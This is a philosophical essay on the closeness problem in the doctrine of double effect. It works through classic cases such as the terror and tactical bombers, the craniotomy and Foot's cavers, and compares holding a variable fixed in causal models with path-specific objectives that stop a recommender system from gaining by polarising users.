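# The closeness problem in double effect and the choice of variables to hold fixed

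## Background: double effect, causal models and holding a variable fixed

The doctrine of double effect is the moral principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Catholic moral theologians developed the doctrine, but it is now used much more widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited it in a 1997 US Supreme Court decision against physician-assisted suicide, to defend pain relief that might hasten death.

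The closeness problem is a well-known weakness of the doctrine of double effect. Many harms are so closely connected to an agent's means that the agent can claim to have intended only the means. A similar problem arises in machine learning when designers train an artificial agent on an objective that leaves out the agent's influence on a part of the world they have chosen. Causal models, which represent a situation as variables connected by arrows, can express both problems in the same form.

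### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Most accounts trace the doctrine of double effect to an article in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Augustine had denied that a private person may kill to save himself. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, and that the intended effect determines the act's moral character. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is outside his intention. But the act is unlawful if he uses more force than he needs to defend himself, and a private person may not intend to kill even in self-defence. Soldiers and officers of the law may, provided they act for the common good and not from private spite.

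Scholars disagree about whether this passage contains the modern doctrine. If "intend" covers only a person's ultimate end, Aquinas lets the defender kill as a means of surviving and forbids only killing for its own sake. The Jesuit Leonardus Lessius read him that way in the seventeenth century, and Vicente Alonso defended a similar reading at length in a 1937 dissertation. Another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan, replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas elsewhere counts intermediate ends as intended. Mangan added that in the article itself Aquinas describes public officials who "intend" a killing and refer it to the common good, which is killing as a means. The second argument is stronger because it relies only on the disputed text.

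The modern doctrine does not wait on the answer. It counts means as intended. In Mangan's formulation, which later writers often quote, a person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good effect.
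4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Unlike the second condition, which concerns the agent's mind, the third concerns the order of causes. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* words the third condition slightly differently, requiring that the good effect flow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one, in the order of causality though not necessarily in time. On either wording, applying the doctrine requires first knowing which event causes which.

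The doctrine also does not excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot compared merchants who sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to drum up orders for graves. The gravediggers aim at the deaths and the merchants only foresee them, but the merchants are still murderers because earning a living does not justify those deaths. They fail the fourth condition, as would a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Many defenders require more than proportion. Michael Walzer, writing on war in 1977, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small.

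Foot thought the distinction drew its appeal from pairs of cases in which we reach different verdicts even though the same numbers of lives are at stake. The driver of a runaway tram may steer towards one man on the track to avoid five, but a judge may not frame and execute one innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. The doctrine explains the contrast, because the judge needs the man's death and the driver does not. Foot herself had come to prefer a different explanation, that the duty not to injure people outweighs the duty to aid them. Both sides continued to use her cases as their standard examples.

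Traditional Catholic applications of the doctrine treat the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute. A secular version can make the weaker claim that a justification good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing it as a means.

### The bombers and the surgeons

Two pairs of cases recur throughout the literature. In one, a terror bomber kills civilians in order to break the enemy's morale, while a tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory and foresees that the raid will kill civilians nearby. (Some philosophers call the second pilot a "strategic" bomber, a habit that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, follow while conceding that "tactical" is more accurate.) Jonathan Bennett, in lectures on morality and consequences printed in 1981 in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, stripped the pair of distractions by giving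 both raids the same ten thousand deaths and the same probabilities. What remains is a difference in causal structure:

```
terror raid:    bombs → deaths → lower morale

tactical raid:  bombs → factory destroyed → weaker enemy
                bombs → deaths
```

Bennett rejected the common view that the terror bomber kills "directly" and the tactical bomber does not. The bombs kill people directly in both raids. The causal structures differ in the effects of the deaths, which in the tactical raid include nothing the pilot needs.

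The other pair comes from obstetrics. In the first case, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon performs a craniotomy, crushing the child's skull so that it can pass. In the second, a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, and the fetus dies. Traditional casuists forbade the craniotomy as intended killing but allowed the hysterectomy because they took the death to be a side effect. The Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal authority, issued rulings on such conflicts between 1884 and 1902. According to *Magisterial teaching on vital conflicts*, however, the Church has in practice tolerated debate about craniotomy among faithful Catholic scholars for the past forty years.

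This pair is much less clear-cut than the bombers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death does nothing to save the mother, so by the doctrine's own wording it should count as a side effect of the craniotomy too. Foot thought this reading made nonsense of the doctrine, since the crushing of the skull and the death are "much too close" to treat separately. She also admitted that the doctrine's defenders would have trouble saying what counts as too close.

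### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model makes the informal arrows in the bombing cases exact. It consists of variables, which are features or quantities that can take two or more values, and functions that determine each variable's value from the values of its immediate causes. An arrow runs from one variable to another when the first appears in the function for the second.

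Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a small example that will serve for the purpose. A recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks:

```
posts → opinion → clicks
posts → clicks
```

Posts are the decision, so they have no function until the agent picks a policy. Clicks are the utility, which the agent maximises. Each variable also has its own background factor, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. A probability distribution over these factors represents all the uncertainty.

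Some invented numbers show how the parts fit. Let posts be 1 if political and 0 if not, and let opinion be 1 if the user becomes polarised and 0 if not. Take a user whose opinion simply follows the posts, and suppose that

clicks = 10 − 2 × posts + 5 × opinion.

Apolitical posts earn 10 clicks. Political posts earn 13, because they polarise users and polarised users click more, although users find the posts themselves slightly off-putting. Two directed paths, or chains of arrows all pointing the same way, lead from posts to clicks. Choosing political posts lowers clicks by two along the direct path and raises them by five along the path through opinion. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its utility by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision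 through the variable to the utility. The path from posts through opinion to clicks meets this condition.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding its function and leaving every other function unchanged. If someone sets opinion to 0 by intervention, posts no longer affect opinion, and political posts earn 8 clicks. The posts themselves do not change, because an intervention on a variable can affect its descendants but not its causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018).

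Bennett needed this feature to distinguish his pilots. He asked whether each pilot would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. If each pilot changes only that belief, both still fly, since the terror bomber still believes that morale will fall. If each also revises everything he would infer from the absence of deaths, neither flies, because even the tactical bomber concludes that the factory will survive. The pilots differ only if each revises his beliefs about what the deaths would cause but keeps his beliefs about what would cause the deaths. An intervention that sets deaths to zero likewise changes their effects and leaves their causes alone. Bennett accepted the resulting distinction as clear and true but saw no reason for it to matter morally, and drawing it in a causal graph does not supply one.

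Computer scientists have since used models of this kind to define intention formally. For example, to decide whether an agent intends an outcome, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Reasons that Agents Act* whether some other action would be just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses this test to distinguish deception from accidental misleading.

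### Scoring an action with a variable at its default

A designer who does not want the recommender to gain from polarising people can hold opinion fixed. The designer then evaluates each action as if opinion had kept a default value, regardless of the action's real effect on it. The designer could instead score opinions as good or bad, but few people would trust anyone to write that scale.

The designer first picks a reference action *d*₀, say apolitical posts, and uses the model to calculate the opinion *O*(*d*₀) that the user would have under it. The designer then calculates the clicks for the action being evaluated, *d*, using that opinion instead of the one *d* would produce. The score is clicks(*d*, *O*(*d*₀)). For the user above, *O*(*d*₀) is 0. Apolitical posts score 10 and political posts score 8, so the ranking reverses.

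The default can differ between users. Another user might become polarised whatever the site shows, so that user's default opinion would be 1, and the scores would be 15 for apolitical posts and 13 for political ones. Both passes use the same background factors, so the comparison is with what would have happened to that particular user.

A user's opinion can still change when the score holds it fixed. Suppose political posts were mildly attractive in their own right, so that they added two clicks instead of costing two. With opinion at its default of 0, they would score 12 against 10, so the recommender would show them and the first user would become polarised just as before. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop training objectives on this pattern in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They distinguish their aim both from keeping a variable constant and from trying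 not to influence it. Their agent has no incentive to use the variable as a means, but it may still change it as a by-product. Civilian deaths are likewise a by-product of the tactical bomber's action, and in both cases the worry is that a by-product can be terrible even when nobody aimed at it.

### Two meanings of screening off

When the designer holds a variable fixed, the variable *screens off* any influence that reaches the objective only through it, meaning that the influence no longer counts. In the first version of the example, opinion screens off the five clicks that political posts gain by polarising the user, but the two clicks that they lose directly still count.

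Hans Reichenbach introduced the phrase with a different meaning in a 1956 book. In his sense, C screens off A from E when A makes no further difference to the probability of E once C is given: P(E | A and C) = P(E | C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this with a barometer. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, but it makes no further difference once we know that the air pressure has dropped, because the drop in pressure causes both. In a causal chain, an intermediate cause also screens off a remote one from the effect. David Papineau stresses that "controlling" for a variable in this sense requires only attention to the right conditional probabilities, not manipulation.

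Either kind of screening off can occur without the other. If there is no direct arrow from posts to clicks, opinion screens off posts from clicks in Reichenbach's sense, meaning that among users who share an opinion, knowing which posts they saw doesn't help predict their clicks. A recommender trained on plain clicks would still gain by changing opinions. If there is a direct arrow, posts and clicks stay correlated among users with the same opinion, so Reichenbach's condition fails, but holding opinion at its default still removes everything the posts gain through it. Reichenbach's relation is a property of a probability distribution, whereas the other kind exists only because somebody chose to score actions that way.

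### Where the variables come from

All of this assumes that someone has already drawn the graph. A modeller cannot use the arrows to decide which variables to include, because the arrows depend on that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one variable can be a direct cause of another relative to one set of variables, and stop being so when the modeller adds a third that lies between them.

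In the terror raid above, "deaths" sits on the path to lower morale. Bennett argued that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. A modeller who follows Bennett will put "seeming dead" on the path and move "deaths" to a side branch, where they look like a side effect, as they are for the tactical bomber. A designer might similarly replace the recommender's "opinion" variable with two variables, what the user believes and how angry the user is, and hold only the beliefs fixed. Clicks gained by making users angry would then count in full. These changes alter the list of variables but not how the pilots or the recommender behave. The moral test and the training objective both need a list of variables that could be held fixed, and neither provides one.

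## How a harm drops out of what is strictly intended

Moving the civilians' deaths to a side branch may look like a trick that suits only the terror bomber. In fact it works on almost any harm that someone inflicts as a means. The argument behind it runs:

1. An agent intends only what the plan needs in order to work, under the description that makes it work.
2. The plan needs something short of the harm.
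3. So the agent does not intend the harm.
4. The doctrine of double effect reserves its stricter standard for intended harm, so it does not forbid the act on account of this harm.

This is the closeness problem in its usual form.

### Why an agent intends so little

The opening premise is strict intention, a view that some of the doctrine's firmest defenders hold. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes choosing as adopting a proposal, which contains an end and whatever means the agent takes to be necessary for it. All other effects fall outside the intention, even if the agent foresees them with certainty and could not have separated them from the means. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades chooses to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body. He knows this will almost certainly kill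 him, but he does not choose his death, which is how the doctrine distinguishes his act from suicide.

In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls the same view the narrow conception of an intended means. On this conception, what the agent intends may include no more than what she believes her end requires.

The main support for strict intention is that intentions explain what people do. Suppose a pilot bombs a city without knowing that his cousins are there. McMahan points out that the pilot intends to bomb the civilians but does not intend to bomb his cousins. That verdict is easy because the pilot doesn't know his cousins are there, whereas agents in closeness cases know what will happen. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, argues that knowledge makes no difference by itself. Learning that an action will have some further feature changes the agent's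 intention only if the feature helps to explain why the agent acts.

Bennett reached the same result with an example in which nobody dies. A politician sets out to break up a trade union for a month so that it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure that a union broken up for that long will never re-form, but he does not care whether it does, and he would act the same way if he expected it to recover in January. It seems natural to say that he intends the month-long breakup and merely foresees that it will be permanent. Bennett drew from this the general rule that intending a compound result means intending each of its parts, so a person who has no use for one of the parts does not intend the compound. The politician therefore does not intend to kill the union, if killing it means ending it for good. The example is useful because no one has a moral stake in the answer.

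Someone could accept every step of this argument and still condemn terror bombing. An act that escapes the ban on intended harm still needs a proportionately grave reason, and it may be wrong on grounds unrelated to double effect. But accepting the argument means giving up the doctrine's explanation of why a terror raid is worse than a tactical raid that kills just as many people, and that explanation was the main reason for wanting the doctrine.

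### A cave, a skull, a raid and a zoo

Foot introduced the problem with a story about cavers who let a fat man lead the way out of a cave. He gets stuck in the mouth, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises, and they must either blast him out with a stick of dynamite or drown. Foot imagines them pleading that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to get him out of the opening. The plea fits what they strictly intend, because their plan needs only a clear way out, which they would have even if he somehow survived the explosion. Foot thought that believers in double effect would rightly reject the plea.

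Foot ridiculed the plea but did not always object to the explosion. In one version of the story, the man's head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. She thought it reasonable to use the dynamite in that case, and she criticized the absolute ban on intended killing for ruling it out even there. In the other version, his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him, so there is a real conflict between his life and theirs.

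A surgeon who performs a craniotomy can similarly argue that he does not strictly intend the child's death. He needs the skull to be narrow enough to pass through the birth canal, and as Hart pointed out, the mother would be just as safe if the child survived with a misshapen head.

The terror bomber's plan requires the enemy government to believe that its people are dying. McMahan imagines a case in which the civilians escape into deep shelters and stay there, without their government knowing, until it has surrendered, so the bomber gets everything he wanted even though they survive.

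Pruss and Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, both answer that saying the bomber needs people only to look dead overlooks how he makes them look dead. Delaney says he could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill them. The killing produces the appearance, so it is one of his means. McMahan's case, in which the victims survive unseen in shelters, does not quite refute this. In an example of Pruss's, a man who means to eat a bologna sandwich and eats a salami one by mistake has fed himself, but part of his plan has failed. Likewise, a bomber whose victims survive unseen has reached his end by a route he did not plan. The two sides disagree about whether "what the plan needs" covers only what the end requires or also the route the agent has picked.

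Even if Delaney and Pruss are right about the route, their answer does not cover other versions of the raid. Delaney discusses one he credits to the philosopher Mark Johnston. An evil enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only some screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The other side sets off such weapons over small populated targets, the screens register the explosions, and the enemy surrenders. The killing produces nothing the attackers need, because the screens would have shown the same thing if the weapons had exploded over empty ground that the enemy took to be a town.

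Bennett's own version is also harder to answer than the one about looking dead. He said the bomber needs people's bodies to be inoperative for long enough to convince the enemy that they are dead. Being inoperative until the war ends is part of being dead, just as the month's collapse is part of the union's permanent end. A whole does not cause its own part, so we cannot reply that the bomber kills people *in order to* make their bodies inoperative for a while.

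Gilbert Harman suggested a limit on this kind of dissection: a person who has never mentally separated two results should not count as intending one without the other. Bennett accepted this but thought it made little difference, because a passing thought is enough to separate them. Suppose an arsonist burns down a building for the insurance money. Once he has idly imagined the fire running backwards and restoring the building after the insurer has paid, he no longer counts as intending its permanent destruction. It would be very odd if a bomber's guilt depended on such a daydream, and Bennett called these results absurd. He took them as a reason to keep "intended as a means" out of basic moral thinking, because they followed from the best account of the idea that he could find.

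The last case, from Pruss, does not involve apparent death. An eccentric magnate who always tells the truth offers to give billions to famine relief, enough to save a million lives, if you follow his instructions exactly. You must buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You shoot him and plead that you intended to kill a mammal, and that its being human was of no interest to you. Delaney's answer does not help here because there was only one death, so you did not kill a human being in order to bring about the death of a mammal. Pruss concludes that the plea is a serious problem for the doctrine as traditionally worded.

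### Four ties between means and harm

Fischer and colleagues treat the cave, the craniotomy and the seeming deaths as parallel problems. The same argument applies to all of them, but they differ in how the means is connected to the harm, and at least four kinds of connection are worth distinguishing.

When the tie is *causal*, the means brings about the harm as a further event. Crushing the child's skull causes the child's death, which is a separate event from the crushing.

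With a *constitutive* tie, one state of affairs makes up another instead of causing it. When a man's body lies in small pieces, being in pieces is what his being dead consists in, not a cause of his later dying. In Delaney's version of the cave case, the fat man blocks the airway to a vault, and two trapped safe-crackers decide to dismember him so that they can breathe. Delaney allows that killing the man seems to be no part of their means, but he finds dismembering and killing too tightly linked to separate.

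With a *lawlike* tie, the laws of nature make it impossible, in the circumstances, for the means to occur without the harm, although neither causes or constitutes the other. In Johnston's case, the signal on the screens and the deaths are separate effects of the same explosions, and any explosion that sends the signal from above a crowded town will kill the people below.

The remaining tie is *identity under another description*. The death of the first mammal and the death of the zookeeper are one event. Pruss compares this to the case of Marcus, who stabs Cicero to rid the writer Tully of a competitor, not knowing that Cicero is Tully. Marcus intends Cicero's death and certainly does not intend Tully's, though they are the same death. Whether a person intends an event can therefore depend on how we describe it.

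| Case | What the plan needs | Harm | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholers: "only out of the cave" | A clear opening | The man's death | Causal |
| Potholers: "only into small pieces" | A body in pieces | The man's death | Constitutive |
| Craniotomy | A narrower skull | The child's death | Causal |
| Bennett's terror bomber | Bodies inoperative until the war ends | The civilians' deaths | Constitutive, with a lawlike tie to their staying that way |
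| Johnston's attackers | Explosions that show on the screens | The civilians' deaths | Lawlike |
| The killer at the zoo | The death of the first mammal seen | The death of a human being | Identity |
| Tactical bomber | Explosions at the factory | The civilians' deaths | Causal |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Foot first replied to Hart that an event may be desired under one description and unwanted under another, but that this does not make it two events, one aimed at and the other not. On that view, the tie between the crushing and the death in the craniotomy is identity. She granted only as a fallback that they might be two events, and called them too close. The lawyer Charles Fried's view was similar to her first reply. He wrote that to stab or crush a man *is* to harm him.

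Bennett's answer to Fried applies to both of them. Suppose crushing the head is the same action as killing the child. A man's pulling a trigger may likewise be the same action as his killing his wife, yet he may have intended to pull the trigger without intending to kill her. So even if two descriptions fit one action, an agent who intends it under one may not intend it under the other. Marcus is another example.

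The zoo case also shows how hard it is to rank the cases by closeness. In this particular event, the harm is as close to the means as it could be, because this mammal's death and this man's death are the same death. Yet most mammals are not people, and on most nights in the zoo the killer would have met something else. If we measure closeness by how often a mammal's death is also a person's death, the harm is further from the means here than in any other row of the table.

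### What a loose reading catches

The traditional remedy is to say that an agent also intends whatever is close enough to the means. Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and wrongful acts to targets, and describes this remedy as broadening the intentions so that they hit more easily. But broadening them may also rule out acts that the doctrine is supposed to permit.

McMahan imagines a person under unjust and possibly lethal attack whose only defence is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. She knows that this will kill him in the process of stopping him. Followers of Aquinas say that she intends only to incapacitate him, and McMahan finds this quite plausible. Moschella, discussing self-defence generally, gives a reason for this view: a defender whose blow stunned the attacker without lasting damage would still have achieved her goal.

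Burning an attacker to death is at least as close to incapacitating him as killing civilians is to making them seem dead. Anyone who relies on closeness to say that the terror bomber intends death must apparently say the same of the defender. Delaney replies that the bomber kills people as a way of making them look dead, but then perhaps the defender also kills the attacker as a way of stopping him. McMahan infers that neither closeness nor Delaney's reply is likely to show that the terror bomber must intend to kill.

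One can resist this by admitting that the defender intends to kill and adding that killing an unjust attacker is permissible even when intended. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless deny that intending harm to such an attacker is wrong. Moschella rejects their view because it gives up the ban on intended killing in self-defence, from which the doctrine began. So the flame-thrower is a serious problem for traditional versions of the doctrine, but a much milder one for a secular version that never treated the ban as absolute.

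The tactical bomber raises the same worry about people who have attacked no one. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, quotes a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman in which a school stands next to the munitions plant. The pilot knows that bombing the plant will destroy the school and kill the children inside. Their deaths count as close to the bombing whether closeness means nearness in space and time or certainty. Bennett saw that if certainty is the test, everything sure to follow from an act is intended, and the doctrine is left with only the contrast between means the agent requires and by-products that are merely probable.

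Counting events more carefully does not obviously help, because of a dilemma that Pruss finds in Bennett. If we count events finely, with a different event for every description that differs in meaning, a terror bomber can say that he intended not the civilians' deaths but their deaths-as-a-means-to-peace, and so avoid the charge of intending their deaths. If we count coarsely, the exploding of the bombs and the killing of the civilians are one event, so a tactical bomber who intends the explosion also intends the killing.

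Pruss avoids the problem by counting events coarsely and insisting that an effect is always distinct from its cause. The explosion of the bombs is the cause of the deaths, so it is distinct from them. If "the killing" means an event that includes the deaths, then it is not the explosion, because the condition of the victims' bodies is not part of an explosion.

This is a good defence of the tactical bomber, but it also covers people the doctrine was meant to condemn. Someone who throws a bystander in front of a runaway trolley needs a heavy body to absorb its energy, and that impact too is only the cause of a death. Pruss accepts this consequence and looks for another reason to condemn the act. In the table, the tie is causal in both the craniotomy and the tactical raid, so the kind of tie cannot by itself explain why the traditional verdicts on them differ.

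The physical details of a case cannot settle whether a harm is strictly intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a remark by Shelly Kagan about the soldier who jumps on a grenade. If someone else shoved the soldier onto it, we would certainly say that the shover intended the harm. Yet the body, the blast and the shrapnel are the same in both cases. If the soldier who jumps intends only to absorb the shrapnel, the shover can claim to intend only that the soldier absorb it.

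### Why the doctrine needs a line

McMahan points out that it is almost impossible to fight a modern war without killing civilians, so a believer in the doctrine is pushed towards pacifism if every foreseen killing that is close to the means counts as intended. He adds that nearly everyone condemns terrorism, but the doctrine provides no special objection to it if only what is strictly necessary counts as intended.

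If intention is read strictly, the doctrine also condemns little outside war, because very few plans need a death as such. Foot offered her gravediggers as a plain case of intended killing, but even they need only orders for graves. Their business would be just as good if families merely believed that their relatives were dead, and paid. The cases that clearly remain include those in which someone wants the harm for its own sake, but hardly anybody needed a doctrine to condemn those. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) likewise describes the objection as the claim that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent need hardly ever intend harm. The doctrine would then need a criterion for when a harm is too close to what the agent intends to count as unintended, and this has proved extremely difficult to supply.

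To give a counterexample to the doctrine, an opponent has to show both that the act is wrong and that the harm is unintended, and evidence for either claim tends to weaken the other. Pruss observes that everyone can see the sophistry in "I intended to kill the mammal and not the human." If so, we already believe that the killer intended to kill a human being, and the case is no counterexample. Pruss still thinks that the zoo case meets both requirements, because the victim's humanity plays no part in explaining the shot.

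Another reason not to rely on such reactions is that disapproval may influence them. Experiments by Joshua Knobe, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Part of our confidence that the potholers intend to kill may therefore come from disapproval. That would make the doctrine circular, since it is supposed to use facts about intention to explain why some acts are wrong. Delaney uses the term "backsolving" for the corresponding habit among philosophers of first deciding which acts are permissible and then sorting their effects into intended and foreseen to match. He endorses Alison McIntyre's rule against drawing the distinction in a way that reflects judgments of permissibility, even indirectly.

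Philosophers agree on little about the surgical cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites two who find it hard to see the traditional difference between killing a fetus to save the mother and removing a cancerous uterus, but for opposite reasons. To Boyle (1991), the death looks like a side effect in both operations, while to Davis (1984) it looks like part of the surgeon's means in both.

Neither surgeon needs the fetus to die, since one needs a narrower skull and the other needs the uterus out. That favours Boyle. But removing a uterus with a fetus inside that cannot live elsewhere is about as certain to kill as crushing a skull, which favours Davis if certainty is what makes a harm close. Bennett thought that the traditional verdict confused two rules. A ban on killing the innocent condemns both operations, since both surgeons kill, while a ban on *intentionally* killing them condemns neither.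 He could find no way to condemn only the craniotomy without confusing the two. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged, and Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma that is still unsolved.

The bombers are therefore a better case than the surgeons for testing a proposed line against settled verdicts, though even the data on the bombers are disputed. Moschella cites psychological studies as evidence that the doctrine appeals strongly to many people's intuitions, whereas Di Nucci ran experiments to find the supposed intuition that the two bombers differ morally and found no evidence of it.

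## Views that count sufficiently close harms as intended

Some philosophers keep the doctrine's wording and argue that intending a means sometimes involves intending a harm tied to it. Their accounts must count the child's death in the craniotomy and the civilians' deaths in the terror raid as intended, but not the deaths near the tactical bomber's factory. In *So Close and Yet So Far* (2015), Nelkin and Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions and argued that they all fall short.

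### Harms the agent cannot separate from the means

On the simplest account, an agent intends any effect that she believes she cannot separate from her means. This counts the harms caused by the surgeon and the terror bomber as intended, but it faces Bennett's objection to any test of certainty, because it also implies that a tactical bomber who is sure that civilians will die intends to kill them.

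It does not help to replace the belief with a physical fact and call a harm too close when the means makes it inevitable. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* reports Nelkin and Rickless's objection that removing a cancerous uterus also makes the fetus's death inevitable, and that the tactical raid makes the neighbours' deaths inevitable. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, considers requiring logical entailment instead and finds it too narrow. Crushing a skull does not logically entail that its owner is hurt, so the harm in the craniotomy would not count as too close.

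On another principle, which Michael Bratman called the "package deal" and criticised, an agent who adopts a plan intends every foreseen aspect of it that she seriously considered beforehand. This oddly implies that the tactical bomber intends the civilians' deaths if he agonises over them before flying, but not if he hardly thinks about them.

An example from Pruss suggests that an agent's beliefs about what will happen don't determine what she intends. A ruthless chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, then learns that he will bomb a competitor's offices. She does not care. Because the news explains nothing she does, Pruss concludes that she does not intend the bombing. He still holds her responsible for it, and infers that the doctrine needs a concept other than intention.

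Bennett's own best suggestion, in *The Act Itself* (1995), was that a harm is bound to the means when an ordinary person could not conceive of one without the other. We can easily imagine more accurate bombs, or a fetus surviving outside the womb, but not a baby living with a crushed head or a scattered body put back together. This test sorts the pilots and surgeons in the traditional way. Bennett admitted that it was rather loose, and it also makes intention depend on what people can imagine at the time. Two centuries ago, bringing a fetus to term outside the body would have seemed as fantastic as surviving a craniotomy, so by this test a surgeon who removed a uterus then would have intended a death that a surgeon today merely foresees.

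### Delaney's appeal to the ordinary concept

Delaney thinks the ordinary concept of intention already rules out some of the finest distinctions. He considers a rule designed for Johnston's attackers, whose bombs need only register on the enemy's screens. Under that rule, if someone makes something appear to be so by an act she foresees will make it so, she counts as intending it "for the purposes of employing" double effect. Delaney rejects the rule, objecting that it changes the meaning of "intend" to save the doctrine.

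Delaney offers two alternatives. The attackers may have a single complex intention, to set off the weapons *and* kill the civilians. Or they may have two intentions that a rational person cannot separate, so that any rational person who intends the explosions over a town also intends the deaths. The drawback of the first is that it makes the killing part of the means although it is useless, while the second makes it an end although nobody wants it. Delaney prefers the second because people sensibly say that they intend to do things they do not want to do.

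One of Pruss's examples offers some support for the idea that we can intend what is neither useful nor wanted. Someone pays you ten dollars to send a nerve signal to your hand, so you clench your fist. The clenching is not a means to the signal, since the signal causes it, but it does not seem right to call it a mere side effect either. Still, you have to try to clench your fist to send the signal, whereas Johnston's attackers do not have to try to kill anyone.

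Delaney applies either version only when two effects have what he calls "felt closeness", which he does not try to define. Dismembering a man and killing him have it, but bombing a military target and killing civilians nearby ordinarily do not. He thinks the verdict changes if the pilot uses the civilians as targets. Suppose a pilot can find a small plutonium store only by aiming at the people near it, whose movements his infrared guidance picks up. Delaney thinks this pilot intends to kill them. He compares the case to tuna fishing, in which crews find tuna by following the dolphins that swim above them and then cast their nets over both. He says the crews intend to catch the dolphins even though they would much rather not, but he grants that reasonable people can disagree.

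Nelkin and Rickless asked when we should attribute these complex intentions. Delaney's answer drew on Wilfrid Sellars, who held that if an effect is a strong reason against acting and the agent acts anyway, the agent has chosen that effect too. In *The Doctrine of Double Effect: Some Remarks on Intention and Evaluation* (2015), Delaney conceded that this view counts too many effects as intended. Civilian deaths are always a strong reason against bombing a factory, so the ordinary tactical bomber would intend them too. Delaney now calls the closeness problem "technically intractable" and relies on judgment, much as Justice Potter Stewart did when he said he could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. He also leaves open a case in which a Navy SEAL in a dark room must shoot out a switch directly behind a hostage's heart, and aims by listening for the heartbeat.

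Relying on judgment is risky if disapproval influences it, as Knobe's experiments suggest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, people may say that someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower intends his death, but that someone who diverts it to save five others doesn't intend it. "Felt closeness" could be partly the feeling that an act is wrong. Delaney can fairly answer that nobody needs a moral theory to see something ridiculous in a plan to dismember a man without killing him. That answer is much weaker for the infrared pilot and the SEAL, where people's judgments about what the agent intends are less settled.

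Others try to make the judgment less personal. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues that our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, rather than foresight or any metaphysics of closeness, determines what a person intends. Koons and O'Brien likewise deny that the agent's plan alone gives behaviour its intentional content. They ground intentional action in powers that people have by nature or acquire through social practices. Such a public standard would deal easily with the killer at the zoo, since shooting a man is an ordinary case of killing a man. It is less promising for the case of the surgeons, because people with the same language and medical practices have disagreed for over a century about whether a craniotomy is intended killing.

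### When the means makes up the harm

On FitzPatrick's criterion, an agent who intends a means also intends a harm if the means constitutes the harm and does not merely cause it. The agent must know of the connection, and the connection must be natural, not a product of human rules. The criterion does not depend on anyone's sense of closeness. When the trapped cavers blow up the man in the exit, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. When someone turns a runaway trolley onto a side track, the trolley's change of direction only causes a death there.

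FitzPatrick's criterion applies to states of affairs, not to actions. Turning the trolley and killing the man on the side track may be a single action under two descriptions, in which case a criterion that applied to actions would imply that everyone who turned the trolley intended the death. The trolley's being diverted and the man's being killed are different states of affairs. The tactical bomber can be certain that civilians will die without intending their deaths. FitzPatrick looks only at how the means and the harm are related in the case at hand, so it doesn't matter how often acts of that kind lead to deaths.

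FitzPatrick excludes conventional ties because of an example about grades. A university rule makes any student with an F ineligible for financial aid. A professor who knows the rule and dislikes it can give a deserved F without intending to take away the student's aid, even though being ineligible consists in having the F. He explains this by the involvement of other people, who made the rule and enforce it, whereas no one else is involved in how the cavers' dynamite kills the man.

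#### Is crushing a skull the same as killing?

FitzPatrick treats the craniotomy as a clear case, but he carefully says that the crushing constitutes the child's "being seriously injured or killed". It is hard to deny that the crushing constitutes serious injury, but doubtful that it constitutes the child's being killed, because the child seems to die *of* a crushed skull.

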